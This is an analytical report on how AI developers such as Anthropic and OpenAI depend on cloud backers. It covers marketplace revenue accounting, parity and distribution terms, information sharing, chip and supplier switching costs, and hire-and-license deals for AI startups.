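OpenAI reportedly told its investors and employees that Anthropic's accounting method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. This was false for 2025, when excluding marketplace fees would have lowered Anthropic's revenue by only $351 million, but it was plausible by June 2026, when Reuters reported the remark. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $47 billion. If 48 percent of that came through marketplaces, the fees would have been $3.6 billion a year at the 2025 rate, or $7.9 billion at 35 percent.

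The method also affects how large Anthropic's compute bill looks relative to its revenue. If at least $2.7 billion in fees were subtracted from revenue, the bill for the first half of 2026 would be about two thirds of revenue instead of 55 percent.

Anthropic's revenue is still higher than OpenAI's after this adjustment. If marketplace fees stayed at 35 percent in the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue after fees was about $14.6 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. OpenAI's figure would be higher if it counted Azure's sales of its models in full, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Operating profit is safer to compare because it is the same under either method of counting revenue.

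### Parity terms

A cloud provider has little reason to promote a developer's model if customers can get a better version from the developer directly. Parity terms address this by preventing the developer from offering a newer or better model on its own service than on the partner's cloud.

Suppose a developer finishes a model on March 1 and could release it on its own API that day, but its partner needs three weeks to get the model running on the partner's cloud. Under a strict parity term, the developer must delay its release until March 22. If it has the same term with three providers, it must wait for the slowest.

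Cloud customers benefit because they get the best model without changing suppliers. The developer may benefit too, since the provider's sales staff can recommend the model without worrying that it will soon be out of date. But customers lose one of the best reasons to buy directly from the developer, which pays a marketplace fee when they buy through the provider.

Parity terms are riskier for the developer when the provider has a competing model. The provider could give its own model more time on the market by taking longer to prepare its partner's. But it would lose fees and computing sales during the delay, and might lose some customers to another cloud. Even if the provider never delays on purpose, the developer no longer fully controls its release dates, which matters in an industry where the lead changes often.

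FTC staff described a developer, which they did not name, that effectively had to wait for its partner before releasing models through its own API. OpenAI's current terms with Microsoft include a related promise that new products will come to Azure first. This puts Microsoft ahead of other cloud providers, whereas a parity term would only guarantee it equal treatment.

### Amazon's right to distribute Frontier

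Amazon has a stronger right over Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. Under the partnership that OpenAI (2026) announced in February, AWS is the only outside cloud provider that can distribute Frontier. OpenAI can still sell it directly, but companies that buy their software through Google Cloud cannot get it there.

The April agreement with Microsoft allowed OpenAI to sell on other clouds but did not require it to, so Amazon can keep its right over Frontier. The terms are harder to reconcile for a future Frontier product that Microsoft could also support, because Microsoft would expect to get it first and Amazon would expect no other cloud to have it. The companies have not publicly explained how they would resolve this.

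Amazon and OpenAI are also building a service for Bedrock called the Stateful Runtime Environment. A basic request to a language model doesn't include earlier requests, so the customer's software has to send any relevant history each time. The new service lets an agent keep that history, remember earlier work and use other software and data. The companies designed it to run alongside a customer's other applications on AWS.

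Amazon can charge for distributing these products. It can also earn money from its Trainium chips, which OpenAI has agreed to use to meet some of the demand for Frontier and the new service. Customers whose agents store their work on AWS will have more to move if they want to leave. OpenAI gets access to Amazon's business customers, many of whom it could not easily serve while Azure had exclusive rights to its API.

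OpenAI will also develop customized models for Amazon's consumer applications. Amazon's developers can use them alongside Nova, Amazon's own family of models. Amazon is therefore a customer of OpenAI as well as its investor, supplier, distributor and competitor.

### What a backer can learn

A company that runs and sells another company's models learns a lot about them. FTC staff found that the partnerships gave cloud providers several kinds of technical and business information that other companies might not have, though not every partnership provided all of it. The table lists the main kinds, with examples of how each could help a competitor.

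| Information | Possible use by a competitor |
|---|---|
| Customer counts | Finding out where demand is growing |
| Weekly revenue | Seeing quickly whether a new model or price cut has worked |
| Model specifications | Estimating what the model costs to run |
| Training methods | Avoiding experiments that someone else has already paid for |
| Model outputs for training | Teaching another model to give similar answers |
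| Knowledge carried by embedded engineers | Learning which approaches failed and why |

A backer needs some of this information to sell a developer's model. It must know how much customers use the model in order to bill them, and what hardware the model needs in order to plan its data centers. It does not need the developer's training methods or the right to train on the model's outputs, so a developer in a strong bargaining position could withhold both.

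A company can use another model's outputs to replace some of the work of training its own. It sends a strong model many thousands of questions, then fine-tunes its own model on the answers. The resulting model is often smaller and cheaper to run than the original, and the company doesn't have to pay people to write the answers. Developers commonly forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, so permission to do so is valuable.

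Embedded engineers are employed by one partner but work inside the other. They can solve technical problems much faster than two teams exchanging messages, and some work, such as designing chips jointly, requires close contact. But an engineer who has watched a training method fail will remember it in the next job. A contract can stop the engineer from copying files, but it can hardly stop them from using that knowledge to avoid the same failure.

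Developers also learn from their backers. The partnerships let each side place engineers with the other and share or otherwise obtain training data. For a young company, working with people who have run very large data centers for years may be worth as much as a discount.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that marketplaces give the providers "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate", as Lichtenberg reports. If Google knows that a customer pays $10 million a year for Claude after a 20 percent discount, its sales staff could offer Gemini for slightly less without knowing anything about how Claude works. Anthropic also warns that what the providers see could affect how they allocate computing and which products they promote, according to 龙.

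### The backers' own models

Google has the strongest competing model. It sells Gemini to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers, and it has its own frontier research team, so it would probably gain more from learning Anthropic's prices and customer numbers than from learning its training methods.

Amazon and Microsoft have more to gain from technical information because their own models are weaker. Amazon has Nova, and Microsoft released new models under its MAI name in June 2026. Microsoft also has a license to OpenAI's technology.

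### Could a backer misuse the information, or has one done so?

Most of the public evidence shows that backers have the opportunity and a motive to misuse startups' information, not that they have done so. FTC staff wrote that cloud providers "may be able to use this information to develop their own internal models", including models that compete with their partners'. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that providers may gain insight into its operations that could help their competing efforts. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it began the study, told Axios in November 2026 that the investments create "the deep kind of conflicts".

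Misuse would also be hard for an outsider to detect. If Nova improved, Amazon might have learned from Anthropic, but it might equally have hired good researchers, read published papers or bought more chips. Convincing evidence, such as messages showing that a model team had used a partner's confidential data, would have to come from inside the company. A developer that suspected misuse might hesitate to accuse the company that supplies its chips, so the lack of a public complaint is only weak evidence that no misuse has occurred.

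The backers' record in building their own models is slightly more reassuring. Microsoft and Amazon still depend heavily on other companies' models, even though Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's technology. Either they made little use of what they learned from the startups, or it was not enough to build a frontier model. Their dependence is weaker evidence about whether they used the startups' commercial information, which could help a backer win a customer without improving its model.

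Some of the most harmful ways a backer could use a developer's technology may be legal. If a contract lets the backer train its models on the developer's outputs, it can do so openly, even if the resulting model takes the developer's customers. The developer accepted that risk in exchange for money and computing, and its best protection is to negotiate a narrower license the next time it needs either.

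## How hard it is to change or add suppliers

A developer can resist a backer's demands more easily if it can switch to another supplier. Switching takes money, time and engineering work, partly because of contracts and partly because of technology. Two companies can rewrite a contract quickly when both want to, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they ended Azure's exclusive rights. Rewriting software for different chips can take months, even when the contract allows the switch.

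### How contracts hold a customer

A compute commitment keeps other suppliers out by making it expensive to switch, whereas exclusivity bars them directly. Suppose a developer must pay one provider $10 billion a year whether or not it uses the computing, and a rival offers the same computing for $7 billion. Switching would raise the developer's bill to $17 billion, so the rival can compete only for work beyond what the $10 billion covers.

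A fast-growing developer can add suppliers even when it has large commitments to existing ones. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $276 billion for computing, but in 2026 it needed so much that it also signed large contracts with other suppliers. If its sales fell, it would do best to use the computing it had already promised to pay for, so a cheaper supplier would be of little help.

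FTC staff also worried about how the partnerships combined these commitments with investment. A developer might have to stay on a provider's cloud to receive more investment from that provider, and might accept a longer commitment than it would if it bought computing separately. Anthropic was two years old when it signed its first contract with Amazon, which reportedly ran for five years. Anthropic now seeks long commitments from its own customers too, and Kahn reports that it offers lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments they cannot cancel.

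Cloud providers may also charge egress fees for moving data out, but these probably matter little to a frontier developer. At an illustrative price of five cents per gigabyte, moving 10 million gigabytes would cost $500,000, about what Anthropic spent on compute every seven minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

### Software written for one kind of chip

A trained model is mostly a file of numbers, and copying it is easy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second can copy it in under half an hour.

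The software that runs the model is harder to move. Engineers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch or JAX. Beneath the framework, small programs called kernels carry out each operation on the chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. A fast kernel keeps data in the chip's own memory and uses all of its processing units, so it has to match the layout of that chip. Amazon's Neuron software works only with Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, just as Nvidia's CUDA works only with Nvidia's chips.

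A developer that changes chip families has to replace its kernels and divide the model among the new chips, which may have more or less memory than the old ones. It then has to check the results, because chips can round numbers differently and small errors can build up during training. Finally, it has to make the model fast, because a model that runs at half speed needs twice as many chips for the same work.

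Inference is usually easier to move than training. Small groups of chips can answer customers' requests independently, so a developer can move a few groups at a time. A large training run needs thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, and one faulty part can hold up the rest.

Much of this engineering cost is the same however many chips the developer then uses. If the move costs F, the developer spends C a year on computing and the new chips are cheaper by a share s, the move pays for itself after

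F / (s × C) years

Suppose the move costs $50 million and the new chips are 20 percent cheaper. A developer that spends $100 million a year on computing would need two and a half years to recover the cost, and by then newer chips may be available. A developer that spends $10 billion a year would recover it in about nine days. In practice, engineering costs rise somewhat with size, but the technical barrier is still much lower for Anthropic or OpenAI than for a small startup.

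### OpenAI's move to Azure

In July 2019 Microsoft announced that OpenAI would move its services to Azure. FTC staff suggested that the move was still going on 17 months after the announcement, because a change to OpenAI's public code on December 2, 2020, was labeled "move to azure".

The December change to the GPT-2 code is weak evidence that the move was slow. GPT-2 was an older model, and Microsoft had announced its supercomputer for OpenAI in May 2020, so OpenAI had probably moved its most important work well before December and left some minor tasks until later. OpenAI was then a small company without a mass-market product, and its new supplier had good reason to help, so moving ChatGPT today would be a far larger job.

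OpenAI's accounts give a better idea of how slowly spending moves between suppliers. The company gained some freedom to buy from others in January 2025, although Microsoft kept a right of first refusal until October. About 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue for 2025 still went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors, which cites the reported accounts. Cost of revenue is the direct cost of providing a company's products, and OpenAI's may include revenue share payments as well as computing.

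### Chips from one cloud

At the time of the FTC study, Amazon and Google each offered their accelerators only through their own clouds, so a developer that relied on these chips would have had to change both chips and cloud to leave either company. Renting out chips instead of selling them lets the designer also sell the storage and networking around each chip and keep as many chips as it needs for its own models.

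Google now offers TPUs outside its own cloud as well as on it. It first delivered them to customers' data centers in the second quarter of 2026, according to Ghoshal's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026). Anthropic's lease with Broadcom also provides TPUs outside Google's cloud. Oracle plans to offer them on its cloud in 2027, a first for a rival cloud according to Hale's *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'* (2026). LeMagIT's *Puces IA : Google élargit sa gamme de TPU, pour les entreprises* (2026) reports that the two newest chips in Google's latest range are aimed more at private data centers than at cloud use.

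TPU software is also becoming less of an obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that Meta now serves AI models on TPUs with a new version of SGLang, a program for running models. This version works directly with PyTorch, whereas SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, previously needed Google's JAX framework to use TPUs. Most PyTorch models can now run on TPUs with little rewriting. This mainly helps with inference, and developers may still need to write their own kernels to get the best speed.

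A TPU customer can therefore change the company that houses its chips, but it still depends on Google to supply them. Google keeps most TPUs for itself and its cloud customers. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July that the first priority was having enough "to compete at the frontier in terms of AGI development". In a shortage, a developer that uses TPUs competes for them with Google, which needs them for Gemini.

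Amazon's chips still seem to be tied to its cloud. Under its February 2026 agreement, OpenAI will use Trainium through AWS.

### Designing chips with a backer

A chip designer has to decide years in advance which calculations its chip should do fastest, and a developer can help it choose. Suppose 60 percent of a model's running time goes to moving data to and from memory and 40 percent to calculating. Doubling the memory speed would cut the total time by 30 percent, while doubling the calculating speed would cut it by only 20 percent. A designer that did not know this split might improve the wrong part.

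Anthropic works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, on future versions of Trainium. OpenAI helped Microsoft refine its Maia chip and tested the chip with OpenAI's models. In one of the partnerships that FTC staff studied, a participant estimated that this kind of work had given the cloud providers more performance for their money. Developers can benefit too, since chips that suit their models make those models cheaper to train and run.

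Designing a chip jointly with a backer also makes it harder for the developer to leave. The chip suits the developer's models unusually well, so the developer would lose more by moving to another cloud, and its engineers have spent years learning to use that chip. Joint design helps the backer learn what the developer will need. One provider called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for future AI infrastructure. At least one provider also wanted to make sure that a major developer was not training only on a competitor's chips.

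The developer's rivals may share the benefits. OpenAI's Trainium order includes Trainium4 chips, which Amazon expects to start delivering in 2027. If Anthropic's advice made those chips better, that advice also lowered its main rival's costs.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by designing its own accelerator. OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan in October 2025 to deploy 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI. These chips would not tie OpenAI to one cloud, but OpenAI would have to write the software for them and rely on Broadcom to help develop the chips.

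### Using several clouds

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in spreading its work across different chips. It uses Trainium, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and it rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the software that decides which work runs on which chips. Anthropic says building it took "years of significant investment".

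Anthropic has already paid much of the technical cost of switching suppliers. When it needs more capacity, it can ask several suppliers for offers and use whichever chips are cheapest or available soonest. It must still pay to adapt each new model to each kind of chip.

Azure was OpenAI's only cloud until 2025. OpenAI has since added Amazon, Google and Oracle, among others. Its use of Amazon's Trainium chips will test how quickly a developer used to Nvidia's chips can move a large amount of work to a different kind.

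Anthropic also wants more control over its data centers. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips inside. It can reserve space early and choose the chips later, when its needs are clearer. In Kentucky, for example, it has leased about 401 megawatts of capacity from TeraWulf for 20 years, with delivery due in late 2027 and early 2028. This reduces its dependence on cloud providers but commits it to one site for a long time.

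Most of Anthropic's cloud commitments are still with its backers. Its first public filing showed commitments to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for roughly 57 percent of this, and SpaceX for about a quarter.

### SpaceX

Anthropic's largest supplier outside the three big clouds is SpaceX, which is also a competitor because it owns xAI. SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus said Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. After the first three months, either company could end the arrangement with 90 days' notice.

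Those terms are now out of date. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares them with Anthropic's October filing, which covers several new and amended agreements.

| Term | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | About $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest notice | After three months | January and March 2027 |
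| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

Anthropic expected to have all of the SpaceX capacity in December 2026. It would then pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, or about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as it spent on all its computing in the third quarter. Either company could end the first agreement by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May.

Both companies have the same right to cancel, but it probably favors SpaceX while chips are scarce. SpaceX told US regulators that it could use the capacity for its own models or easily find other customers for it. If SpaceX canceled, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace capacity that takes about two years to build. Elon Musk has said that SpaceX asked for the short term.

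SpaceX would still have a lot to lose. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute that quarter, but neither company states in its filings that the two figures cover the same computing.

The cancellation right will be more useful to Anthropic once it has enough long-term capacity, because it can then drop the SpaceX contracts without paying for years of computing it no longer needs.

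### Lambda, Nscale and other small suppliers

Smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, often called neoclouds, give developers another choice. Their contracts with Anthropic are large relative to their revenue. In August 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend $45 billion over six years at a West Virginia campus run by Nscale, a London company (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). The average yearly spending is about 23 times Nscale's annual revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*. Anthropic has also committed $11.6 billion to Akamai over seven years, and the yearly average equals 39 percent of Akamai's annual revenue.

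Nvidia-backed Lambda signed a six-year contract with Anthropic at about the same time as Nscale, according to Kitson's *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) reports that Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency mining company, is developing the data center in Texas. Anthropic therefore needs computing capacity from Lambda, which in turn needs a site from Hut 8.

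By November, both contracts were uncertain. According to 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026), Anthropic said in a filing that it had the right to cancel its $34.9 billion agreement with Lambda but did not currently intend to. The article says that Lambda had not completed the data center in time, but Patience says that Lambda missed a deadline for securing a lease. Patience's explanation seems more likely because, according to Anthropic's previous filing, the commitment depended on Lambda securing one.

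Up to $44.6 billion of the Nscale contract depended on financing that Nscale had not yet found. Nscale had promised to use its best efforts to get the money, but that did not guarantee success. Neither contract had collapsed by late November, but Anthropic could not count on the capacity as it could on a data center already in service.

Small suppliers find it harder to borrow than the large clouds do. Patience reports that unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, one of the best-known neoclouds, were yielding around 15 percent. Nvidia has supported many of these companies, but it said it would be "disciplined and selective." It also said its commitments would apply only once a neocloud had its own financing and working capacity, which is little help to a company that needs Nvidia's support to get that financing.

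These problems affect a large part of Anthropic's plans. Its total compute commitments were $895.4 billion in its filing of early November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About $213.8 billion of this, or 24 percent, is conditional or can be terminated (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Lambda and Nscale could account for more than a third of that amount. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027, so most of the risk is to later growth, not to the service its customers use now.

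If a small supplier fails, Anthropic may save money but will have less computing than it planned. It would probably turn to the companies that can pay for new data centers themselves, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In the month before its November 10 filing, it already agreed to buy about $10 billion more from Microsoft and Google through 2033.

### What a developer can move, and how quickly

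The times below are rough estimates for a large developer that already uses several kinds of chip.

| Time needed | What it can move | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Customer requests, between chips that already run the model | Spare capacity |
| Months | A model to an unfamiliar chip, or a large training system to a new cloud | Engineering and testing |
| Two years or more | Gigawatts of work to new data centers | Construction, power and finance |

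Keeping enough spare capacity to cover the loss of a supplier is expensive. If a developer has three suppliers of equal size and wants to keep serving every customer when one fails, the other two must be able to do all the work, so it can normally use only two thirds of its capacity. With *n* equal suppliers, it must leave 1/*n* of its capacity idle. For Anthropic, leaving a third of its computing idle would have cost about $3.3 billion in the third quarter. It could keep less capacity idle by pausing research and training in an emergency and using those chips for customers.

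Anthropic appears to have little spare computing capacity. Patience cites a survey by Futurum, a research firm, in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Gemini. Some of these limits come from the plan a customer has chosen rather than a shortage of chips. But Anthropic already limits so many customers that it would struggle to cope with the sudden loss of a large supplier.

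Having several suppliers helps Anthropic most when it negotiates. If Amazon raises its prices, Anthropic can place its next order with Google, and Amazon knows that Anthropic's software already runs on Google's TPU chips. Having alternatives helps much less in a general shortage, when every supplier has other buyers waiting.

Suppliers are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. SpaceX and most neoclouds use Nvidia's chips, so a problem at Nvidia would affect many suppliers at once. Anthropic gets TPUs through Google's cloud and through its own lease with Broadcom, but both sources depend on Google's design. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes the main accelerators for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and no other manufacturer could replace it soon at that scale.

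## Startups absorbed through hiring and licensing

A developer that cannot get or pay for enough computing power may end up passing its staff and technology to a larger company. Since 2024 this has often happened through a hire-and-license deal, in which a large firm hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. Many people in the industry call this a "reverse acquihire". Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, prefers "pracquisition", because the deal is practically an acquisition.

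### How a deal works

A typical deal has four steps:

1. The large firm offers jobs to the startup's founders and best engineers.
2. It pays the startup for a license to its technology. The license is usually non-exclusive, so the startup can still sell the same technology to others.
3. The startup passes most of the fee to its investors, who may give up their right to sue.
4. A smaller company remains, with the original name, the technology and the employees who did not leave.

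The large firm could hire the people it wants without paying for a license. But the startup's directors have a legal duty to its shareholders, who could sue if the founders left for a rival and the investors got nothing. Hutchinson argues that the license fee serves mainly to settle such claims. Microsoft's deal with Inflection made this purpose explicit: Microsoft paid $620 million for a license and another $30 million for a waiver of legal rights connected with the hiring. Google employees told the Wall Street Journal that they did not know what the company would do with the technology it had licensed from Character.AI.

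An ordinary acquisition takes longer than a hire-and-license deal. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the US authorities of large acquisitions and wait before completing them. Hutchinson cites research that significant merger investigations last nearly a year on average, and some deals still fail afterwards. Penguin Random House agreed to buy the publisher Simon & Schuster for $2.2 billion in 2020. A court blocked the purchase almost two years later, and Penguin had to pay a $200 million breakup fee. A hire-and-license deal usually requires no notification or waiting period, though authorities can still investigate it afterwards.

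The two kinds of deal also divide the money differently. In an acquisition, shareholders generally receive the same price per share, whether they are founders, investors or junior employees. In a hire-and-license deal, part of the money goes to the new hires as pay. Suppose a buyer will spend $1 billion on a startup. In an acquisition, all of it goes to the shareholders. With a hire-and-license deal, the buyer might pay a $600 million license fee, which the startup distributes to its shareholders, and pay the other $400 million to the people it hires.

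| Group | Share of the startup | Acquisition | Hire-and-license deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and engineers the buyer hires | 30% | $300 million | $580 million |
| Other employees | 10% | $100 million | $60 million |
| Investors | 60% | $600 million | $360 million |

The example exaggerates the difference a little. The new hires usually must stay several years to collect all their pay, and the other two groups still own most of what remains of the startup. Many investors are also entitled to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything. Even so, the founders in the example nearly double their money by choosing the deal that pays their investors less.

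### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Microsoft made the first well-known deal of this kind with Inflection in March 2024. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's co-founder, became chief executive of a new division called Microsoft AI. Hutchinson writes that almost all of Inflection's employees went with him, but *The Acqui-Hire Map* (2026), from the recruitment site Fast AI Jobs, puts the share at about 70 percent.

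Inflection's first investors reportedly got back 1.5 times the $225 million they had put in, and those in the second round got back 1.1 times their $1.3 billion. These returns would total about $1.77 billion, far more than the $650 million Microsoft paid. Inflection may have returned money it had not yet spent, or the multiples may include the value of shares the investors kept. The second group had invested less than a year earlier, so its gain was equivalent to 14 percent a year. That is a respectable return, but some of Inflection's backers had hoped the company might one day be worth more than $1 trillion.

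Amazon made a similar deal in June with Adept, which was developing AI agents that could operate ordinary software. It hired the co-founders and much of the engineering team, about two thirds of the staff according to Fast AI Jobs, and licensed Adept's models. David Luan, Adept's chief executive, later led an Amazon research laboratory. Investors had put $414 million into Adept and roughly broke even. Fast AI Jobs puts the license fee at about $25 million, which was too little to repay them on its own, so either Amazon paid much more in total or Adept still had most of its money.

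In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire several important employees, including Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper who had left Google to start the company. Investors reportedly received about 2.5 times what they had invested, the best return of the three deals.

All three startups survived, but none still competed to build the most advanced models. Inflection turned from its consumer chatbot, Pi, to selling AI to businesses. Adept continued under new managers. Character.AI kept its chatbot service and said it would make more use of other companies' models. A startup in this position still owns its technology, but Hutchinson points out that a non-exclusive license to it is worth much less to the next customer once the engineers who built it have left.

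### Deals in 2025 and 2026

Later deals were often larger, and most involved companies that did not primarily develop models.

| Date | Large firm and startup | Startup's main business | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Meta and Scale AI | Preparing training data | About $14 billion for a 49 percent stake |
| July 2025 | Google and Windsurf | Software for programmers | $2.4 billion |
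| September 2025 | Nvidia and Enfabrica | Networking chips | More than $900 million |
| December 2025 | Nvidia and Groq | Chips for inference | $17 billion |
| August 2026 | Nvidia and Poolside | Models for writing code | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for a stake |

Meta's deal with Scale AI is unusual because Meta bought nearly half of the company. Hutchinson considers this friendlier to the existing investors, since Meta also loses if the remaining business declines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Google and OpenAI quickly ended their contracts with Scale AI because they worried that it would pass their confidential information to Meta. Google had been Scale AI's largest customer.

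Google hired Windsurf's founders and their core team, which left most of the staff at a company with no leaders. *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires*, by the venture capital firm Founder Collective, reports that recent employees got nothing until Cognition, another AI coding company, bought the rest of Windsurf a few days later.

Nvidia paid Groq $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion, including interest, within a year, according to the annual filing cited in The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The total is lower than the $20 billion given in many reports. Nvidia (2026) still listed almost all of the $4 billion as a debt in April. Groq founder Jonathan Ross and Sunny Madra were among the executives who moved to Nvidia, according to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*.

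Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the price of the Groq deal as technology and $14.4 billion, about 85 percent, as goodwill. Goodwill is the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to particular assets, and it includes the value of a trained workforce. Under US accounting rules, only the purchase of a business creates goodwill, so Nvidia accounted for the deal as the purchase of a business even though it described it as a non-exclusive license. This does not settle whether the deal was a merger under competition law, which has its own tests. The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia designed the deal to avoid review, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia replied that Groq's story was an example of the American system promoting innovation and rewarding entrepreneurs.

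Groq is still in business. In August 2026 investors, including Nvidia, valued it at $3.5 billion, about a fifth of what Nvidia had paid for the license and staff.

Poolside, the only company in the table that mainly developed models, made a different deal. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports from a letter to Poolside's investors that Nvidia offered jobs to 109 employees but the three founders would stay. Nvidia paid $6 billion to license Model Factory, the software Poolside used to build its models, and Poolside plans to distribute that fee to its investors by the end of 2027. Nvidia also invested $1 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money, which works out to a stake of just under 8 percent. If the $12 billion valuation includes the fee, Nvidia valued the rest of the company at about $6 billion.

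The letter described the deal as "not an acquisition" and "not an acquihire". That claim is more plausible for Poolside than it would be for Inflection, because Poolside kept its founders and Nvidia had a clear use for the software in improving Nemotron, its own family of open-weight models.

More such deals may follow. Google proposed a $1.5 billion deal for the technology and staff of Mechanize, which builds virtual environments for training AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). In October, Nvidia was in early talks with Reflection AI, an open-weight model developer in which it had already invested $800 million. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, lists the options as hiring the staff and licensing the technology, or supporting the company further by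 buying a larger stake or supplying more chips.

### Why these developers gave up their independence

Poolside's history shows how a developer can run out of options. At the end of 2025, it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 GPUs due to start operating in January. It failed and lost the cluster, according to Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report about Poolside's letter to shareholders. In the letter, Poolside argued that data center space and computing contracts had become as hard to get as money. Its managers had an interest in blaming the market, but Nvidia's willingness to pay $6 billion suggests that the technology was not the main problem.

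The 2024 startups faced a similar gap. Training a frontier model then cost close to $1 billion. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion in two rounds, enough to train one such model and part of another. Adept had raised $414 million, less than half the cost of one.

Inflection and Character.AI did not earn enough revenue to cover their costs. Inflection offered Pi free of charge, and most Character.AI users did not pay. Both companies had to keep raising money, and each round had to be larger than the last. By then Microsoft had backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had backed Anthropic. The $650 million Microsoft paid for Inflection's staff was small compared with the $13 billion it had promised OpenAI.

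Cost explains Google's choice less well. Google paid about four times as much in the Character.AI deal as Microsoft had in the Inflection deal, and it seems to have wanted Shazeer back badly enough to accept a very high price.

The shortage of computing also explains little about the deals involving Scale AI, Windsurf and the chip companies. These startups did not need to train frontier models to stay in business, and Scale AI had some of the largest developers as customers. The large firms probably wanted particular people or technology, and would have wanted them even if the startups had been financially healthy.

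### Mistral's different path

Mistral, a smaller developer, has so far remained independent. Its latest funding round raised €3 billion, more than twice what Inflection had raised in its two rounds. Samsung and ASML, which led Mistral's last two rounds, do not sell leading AI models, so they have less reason than Google or Microsoft to move its researchers into their own teams.

Mistral's focus on open-weight models also lets it sell something that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do not, without matching their spending. But specializing in open models is not enough to protect a developer, since Poolside and Reflection did the same. Mistral more likely benefited from combining this specialty with industrial investors and customers who wanted control over their AI systems. Poolside needed $2 billion, less than Mistral's latest round, but could not raise it within six weeks.

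Mistral still has far less money and computing power than the leading developers. If its investors lost patience, its researchers would be as attractive to a large firm as Inflection's were. Its independence in 2026 is therefore some evidence that a developer can avoid these deals by aiming for a narrower market, but weaker evidence that it can avoid them while competing with the leading developers.

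### Removing rivals or rescuing companies

Critics say large firms use hire-and-license deals to remove startups that might have become serious competitors. Hutchinson warns that dominant companies could absorb the value of young rivals without formal oversight. A merger authority can block an acquisition before the companies combine, but it may not learn of a hire-and-license deal until after the staff have moved.

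Defenders reply that many of the startups had no better choice. Mondaq's *Big Tech Looks to AI Startups to Secure Talent* blames stricter merger enforcement, which it dates to the FTC's inquiry into large technology companies' past acquisitions. On this account, startups could not sell themselves and had trouble raising more money, so companies found another way to make a deal. That may explain why the practice began in 2024, but ordinary acquisitions were still possible in 2026. Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for $12.93 billion a month after the Poolside deal. Companies probably also like the speed of these deals and the freedom to choose which employees to take.

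The prices help somewhat in deciding between the two views, but less than they seem to. Adept's investors only broke even, which is consistent with a rescue but also with weak bargaining power, because once founders want to leave, investors have to accept almost any offer worth more than what would be left of the company. The Groq deal, at $17 billion, is hard to describe as a rescue. Inflection falls in between. It was short of money for frontier training, but it had raised $1.3 billion within the previous year and might have found a narrower business with its original team, as Mistral did.

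The effect on competition also depends on which company does the hiring. Microsoft had weak models of its own when it hired Suleyman, and his division has since released models that could make the company less dependent on OpenAI. The deal removed one independent developer from the frontier, but it may have given OpenAI a stronger competitor. Google was already a leading developer when it rehired Shazeer, so that deal strengthened its existing position.

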